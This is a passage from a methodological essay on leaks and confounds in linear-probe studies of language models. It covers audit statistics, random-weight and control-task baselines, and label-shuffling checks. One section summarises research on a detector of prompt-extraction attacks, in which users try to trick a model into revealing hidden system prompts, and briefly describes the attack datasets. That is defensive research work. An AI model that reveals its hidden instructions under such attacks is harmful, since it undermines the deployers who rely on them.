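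If the auditors found no faults in 60 papers, the true rate could still be about 5%. When a share $p$ of papers have a fault, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 60 is $(1-p)^{60}$. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

The limit is higher if the auditors miss some of the faults:

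| Papers audited, with no faults found | Upper limit if auditors catch every fault | Upper limit if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 19.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

These limits apply only to papers with usable code, and only if the papers are independent. If the 60 papers came from 20 groups that each shared all their code and data, the effective sample size would be only about 20, and the limit would be close to 14%.

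An audit that did find faults would also give imprecise estimates. For example, if 6 of the 60 papers had a leak and the claims in 2 of those 6 failed after correction, the estimated rates would be 10% for leaks and 3% for failed claims, with 95% intervals of 4% to 21% and 0.4% to 12%. That would be enough to tell whether leaks are rare or widespread, but a precise estimate of how many conclusions are false would take several hundred papers.

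## Which checks catch which leaks

Most of the checks so far look for a particular fault, such as visible padding or a fixed answer letter. Researchers also use four general controls: randomising the model's weights, giving the probe a meaningless task, probing the model's input, and shuffling the labels. People often draw stronger conclusions from these controls than the results support.

### Models with random weights

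In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights and no training. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged each sentence's activations. Some directions in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive ($p < 0.05$), and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

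The correlations are weak, and according to the paper, they should disappear after a correction for the number of tests. The probe's success is more robust because random weights scramble a word's vector in much the same way each time, so the activations still indicate which words a sentence contains.

The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained model with random copies of itself instead of with guessing. If $T$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained model and $T_b$ its accuracy on random copy $b$, then with $B$ copies

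$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100. The researchers used 100 copies in three experiments:

- On the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT was far better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the random copies.
- On parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better, and the effects were much smaller than in the comparison with guessing.
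- On the latitude and longitude of places, they kept the word vectors of a small model, Pythia-160M, and randomised only the layers above. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained model's last layers were about 25 standard deviations better than the random ones.

The paper warns that a layer can contain information about parts of speech even if it doesn't beat the random copies, because the word vectors already contain much of that information. Which parts of the model are randomised also matters. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) keeps the middle of the model random but trains the word vectors on the task, which should make the baseline harder to beat.

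A randomly initialized model can also reproduce a leak. Before training, attention scores are usually close to zero, so each head spreads its attention almost evenly. With $m$ visible padding tokens and $t$ real ones, the padding gets about $m/(m+t)$ of the attention, or half if there are 20 of each. If the researcher caches the random model's activations in the same faulty way, a probe trained on them may also score highly. A high score means that something other than the model's training could explain the result, but it doesn't show whether that is a leak or ordinary information about words.

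A probe can score low on a model with shuffled weights even when there is a leak, because some cues only appear in a trained model. One researcher had Llama-2-13B read statements that began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", half of which contained "not". Probes could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. After the researcher shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect each word, but they identified the combination no better than a simple rule that is right 75% of the time.

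### Control tasks

A probe for parts of speech could succeed by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without using anything the model has worked out from the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can do this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and applied it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Its selectivity is

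$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, an older language model, and on an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors:

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
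| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural network was only 0.1 points better on the real tags but much better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The last two rows show how a random baseline can mislead. ELMo's second layer scored only slightly higher than the untrained network, but this doesn't show that training added nothing. Words were harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe probably relied more on other information there.

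*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same random-tag check for parts of speech in African languages. The check suits labels that belong to single words, but it reveals little about most leaks, because a probe that is bad at memorising random tags can still pick up a simple cue such as "not".

### Probing the embedding layer

The embedding layer holds each token's vector before attention adds information from other tokens. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes at every layer of Gemma 3 1B on activations averaged over the text. The first task was to tell positive adjectives from negative ones in fixed sentence templates. Accuracy on adjectives not used in training was already 100% at the embedding layer, because words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar vectors.

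In the second task, "not" reversed the label, so that "not wonderful" was negative and "not terrible" was positive. Neither the adjective nor "not" alone predicts the label. Accuracy was 50% at the embedding layer and rose to 100% by layer 8, so the later layers must have combined the words. The experiment with "Alice" and "not" is a reason for caution, because a trained model may combine words in ways that serve no obvious purpose.

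High accuracy at the embedding layer is a warning sign when the claim is about a property that depends on how words combine, such as whether a statement is true or a request is malicious. The model may still represent that property in later layers, but results on the dataset can't show this if the words alone predict the label. High accuracy at the embedding layer is expected for properties that individual words convey, such as topic or language.

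The check works differently if the probe reads a single token. When every prompt ends in the same token, a model with rotary positions gives that token the same embedding vector each time, so a probe should do no better than chance. A higher score means the final tokens differ between the classes, perhaps because of how the researcher chose them. In GPT-2, a higher score could also come from text length or wrong position numbers. The check can't detect visible padding at this layer because padding affects real tokens only through attention.

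### Why shuffled labels miss most leaks

In a shuffled-label control, a researcher randomly reassigns the labels, trains a new probe and tests it on held-out examples. If the new probe's accuracy falls to chance, people often take this as evidence that the original probe had found the intended property.

Shuffling the labels can't distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects a cue correlated with truth, because it breaks the label's link to both. Suppose there are 50 true statements and 50 false ones, and "not" occurs in 5 of the true and 45 of the false. A probe that detects "not" is right 90% of the time. After shuffling, about half of the statements with "not" are labeled "true", so the word no longer predicts the label and the probe's accuracy falls to about 50%. The accuracy of a perfect truth detector would fall by the same reasoning to about 50%.

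*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) demonstrated this with neural networks trained on EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity. Probes on all five networks identified which of two datasets a recording came from with an AUROC of 1.000. With shuffled labels, the average AUROCs were between 0.488 and 0.506. If all the patients had come from one dataset and all the healthy people from the other, a "disease" probe could have passed this shuffled-label control just by detecting the dataset.

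A result can also pass the shuffle control and fail the comparison with random weights. One of Zare's probes separated people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.836, which fell to 0.503 when the diagnoses were shuffled. But a probe on the same network with random weights scored 0.835, so the network's training seems to have contributed almost nothing to the result.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, used shuffled labels to check a detector of "context leakage", which here means tricking a model into revealing hidden instructions or documents. The detector adds a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the user's request. A small neural network then classifies the request using the probabilities the model assigns to the words in that sentence. With shuffled labels, the AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.531 for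 all 11 models. They concluded that the original scores did not come from memorised examples or "contamination in the evaluation pipeline".

The random-label control shows that the procedure doesn't give high scores for arbitrary labels. It would have exposed, for instance, a script that tested the detector on its own training examples. But even a classifier that memorises all its training data should score about 0.5 on new examples with random labels, so the control can't show how much the detector memorised.

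Shuffling the labels also can't rule out a dataset leak. In the tests on hidden instructions, the harmless requests all came from Natural Questions, a collection of ordinary questions, and the attacks came from two collections of attack templates, so the source predicted the label perfectly. One of Zhang and colleagues' comparison methods used the probabilities of the input's last 20 tokens, without the added sentence. Its AUROC was at least 0.954 on familiar attacks but between 0.557 and 0.903 on new ones, and they attribute the drop to surface patterns. They didn't shuffle the labels for this method, but its AUROC would presumably have fallen to 0.5 too.

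Their other tests are better evidence. The main detector had an AUROC of at least 0.944 when both the attacks and the hidden text were new. When they replaced the detector's sentence with one about planning a weekend trip, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.83 in the nine models they tested. The original wording therefore helped, but some of the signal was not specific to revealing secrets.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about probes that detect wrong medical answers. Their AUROC fell from 0.71–0.77 to an average of 0.488 with shuffled labels, and the paper infers that they were not reading "spurious structure". The control was more useful for estimating how much choosing the best of many layers can inflate a score. At the best layer for each combination of model and writing style, the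 shuffled AUROC averaged 0.557. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats shuffling only as a test of whether the score depends on the real labels, and uses a separate text-only baseline to look for word cues.

### Shuffles that keep the cue

Shuffling labels can reveal a leak if it breaks their link to the intended property but preserves their link to the cue. To find a split leak, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, 2017) shuffled diagnoses between patients but gave all of one patient's recordings the same new diagnosis. They kept the random split, which put recordings from the same patient in both training and test sets. The classifier could then no longer learn the disease, but it could still recognise patients, so an AUROC clearly above 0.5 reveals the leak. The earlier example of coin tosses for news articles works the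 same way.

A researcher can test for a dataset leak by shuffling labels only among examples with the same value of the suspected cue. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, did this with classifiers that detected Parkinson's disease from how people walked. The patients were older than the healthy participants and more often female. Shuffling diagnoses only among people of the same gender and similar age still gave an AUROC of about 0.7, which must have come from age and gender. The original AUROC was above 0.81, and the researchers estimated that it would have been about 0.66 without those two cues.

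*Excess Separability* (2026) measures how much a probe's accuracy exceeds that of a classifier that uses only unwanted features, rather than changing how the labels are shuffled. A probe that relies on those features alone has little or no advantage over the classifier, so it should fail this check even with the real labels.

The timing of the shuffle also matters. If a researcher shuffles the labels in a finished cache, the activations keep the padding they got under the real labels. If she shuffles the labels before caching and then caches the two false classes separately, any difference in padding follows the false labels, and a probe may score above chance. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies this principle to interventions by running directions fitted to shuffled labels through the same procedure as the real ones. Any effect the shuffled-label directions have must come from the procedure.

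### All the checks compared

In this table, "catches" means the check should expose the leak if done properly. "Sometimes" means the check covers only some forms of the leak, or its result can have another explanation.

| Check | Computation leak | Selection leak | Dataset leak | Split leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on held-out examples | Misses: same faulty cache | Misses: same faulty choice of token | Misses: same cue | Misses: related examples on both sides |
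| Rerun the original code | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Recompute each text alone | Sometimes: misses faults that also occur without padding | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Try many amounts of padding | Sometimes: padding faults only | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Change later text or packed neighbours | Sometimes: that kind of fault only | Misses: the vector is correct but comes from the wrong token | Misses | Misses |
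| Inspect the attention mask | Sometimes: the fault may be elsewhere | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Choose tokens again, using only the text so far | Misses | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Predict the label from position and length | Sometimes: if padded length is included | Sometimes: if positions differ between classes | Sometimes: length cues only | Misses |
| Train a text-only baseline | Misses: the text contains no fault | Sometimes: if the text ends at the chosen token | Sometimes: only cues it can use | Sometimes: words can identify a passage |
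| Reword texts, reverse cues or delete words | Misses | Misses | Sometimes: a drop can have other causes | Misses |
| Run the probe on unrelated text | Misses | Misses | Sometimes: if the cue is recognisable | Misses |
| Predict the source dataset | Misses | Misses | Sometimes: the probe may not use the source | Misses |
| Regress out the source | Misses | Misses | Sometimes: uninformative if each label has one source | Misses |
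| Hold out whole sources | Sometimes: if their caches lack the fault | Misses: same faulty choice of token | Sometimes: sources can share a cue | Catches, if sources share no texts |
| Use a grouped or contiguous split | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Train a baseline on closeness or group identity | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Re-encode answers or use free text | Misses | Misses | Sometimes: answer-format cues only | Misses |
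| Steer with random vectors | Misses | Misses | Misses: they contain almost none of the cue | Misses |
| Steer with a vector for the suspected cue | Sometimes: for example, a padding vector | Sometimes: for example, a position vector | Sometimes: only the suspected cue | Misses |
| Randomise the model's weights | Sometimes: padding and position can still show | Sometimes: token differences can still show | Sometimes: word cues can still show | Sometimes: words can identify a passage |
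| Use a control task with random word tags | Misses | Misses | Sometimes: warns of reliance on single words | Misses |
| Probe the embedding layer | Sometimes: position errors, but not visible padding | Sometimes: if the chosen tokens differ | Sometimes: word cues, if averaged over the text | Sometimes: averaged words can identify a passage |
| Shuffle labels in the finished cache | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
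| Shuffle labels before caching | Sometimes: if caching depends on the label | Sometimes: if the choice of token depends on the label | Misses | Misses |
| Shuffle labels between whole groups | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches, if the original split is kept |
| Shuffle labels within levels of a cue | Sometimes: if the cue is padding | Sometimes: if the cue is position | Sometimes: only the chosen cue | Misses |

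Dataset leaks are the hardest to rule out, because each check covers only some of the possible cues. For the other three kinds, the researcher can at least compare the cache, the choice of tokens or the split with a correct version.

### A dataset with two leaks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents sarcasm, and has 2,000 product reviews, half of them sarcastic. She caches each class separately without an attention mask, so padding separates the classes by 2 standard deviations along one direction in the activations. The sarcastic reviews also contain more words of praise, which separates the classes by another 1.5. Sarcasm itself separates them by only 0.5. If these three signals are independent and normally distributed, the best linear probe has

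$$d = \sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2 + 0.5^2} = 2.55, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.964$$

Suppose also that a random model carries the padding and word signals at full strength, but not sarcasm. With 1,000 reviews for training and 1,000 for testing, the expected results are:

| Check | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Held-out reviews from the original cache | 0.964 |
| Shuffled labels in that cache | 0.500 |
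| Grouped split by product | 0.964 |
| Random weights, cached the same way | 0.961 |
| Text-only baseline | 0.856 |
| New probe after recomputing every review alone | 0.868 |
| The same, with labels shuffled among reviews with equal praise | 0.856 |
| New probe on new reviews with praise balanced between classes | 0.638 |

The first three results look reassuring. The random model's result is the first sign of a problem, but it doesn't identify the cause. Recomputing the cache removes the padding leak and lowers the score to 0.868. Words of praise account for most of the remaining score, since shuffling that preserves this cue still gives 0.856. The difference of 0.012 is about one standard error, so the researcher can't yet tell whether the model represents sarcasm.

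The AUROC of 0.638 on the balanced reviews is about eight standard errors above 0.5, so the signal is weak but real. She needs to train a new probe to find it, because the probe from the original cache puts three times as much weight on praise as on sarcasm and would have an AUROC of only about 0.545 on correctly cached, balanced reviews.

The order of the checks matters too. If she had used the praise-preserving shuffle before fixing the padding, she would have compared 0.964 with 0.856 and might have attributed the difference to sarcasm.

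### An order of work

The cheapest checks come first here, and the researcher should fix any fault before continuing, because it can distort the later results.

1. Read the code and count. Check the mask, the position numbers and the padding side, and whether caching or token choice depends on the label. Compare text lengths and padded lengths between classes, and look for groups that appear in both training and test sets.
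2. Recompute about 100 texts alone and compare them with the cache. On a few of them, try different amounts of padding and change the later text.
3. Train the inexpensive baselines: text only, position and length, group identity, and the embedding layer.
4. Use a grouped split, then shuffle the labels between groups and within levels of any suspected cue. An ordinary shuffle is also worth running to find errors in the scoring code.
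5. Run the random models. Twenty copies take about 20 times as much computation as the original cache, but one or two are enough to reveal a large problem.
6. Collect or write new data. Hold out whole sources, balance or reverse the cues, and re-encode the answers. For steering, also test free-form responses.

Studies with only one source per label, like the one on types of reasoning, should start planning the last step before they cache anything.

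### What a paper should report

- The model and library versions, the padding side, how the code set the mask and position numbers, and the largest difference between cached and freshly computed vectors.
- The exact rule for choosing tokens, and whether it uses the label or later text.
- What the split keeps together, and the number of independent groups on each side.
- The probe's score beside those of the text-only, position-and-length, embedding-layer and random-weight baselines, all on the same test set.
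- What the researchers shuffled, at what stage and how many times.
- The score on each held-out source, or a statement that the study had only one source per label.
- The cues they did not test.
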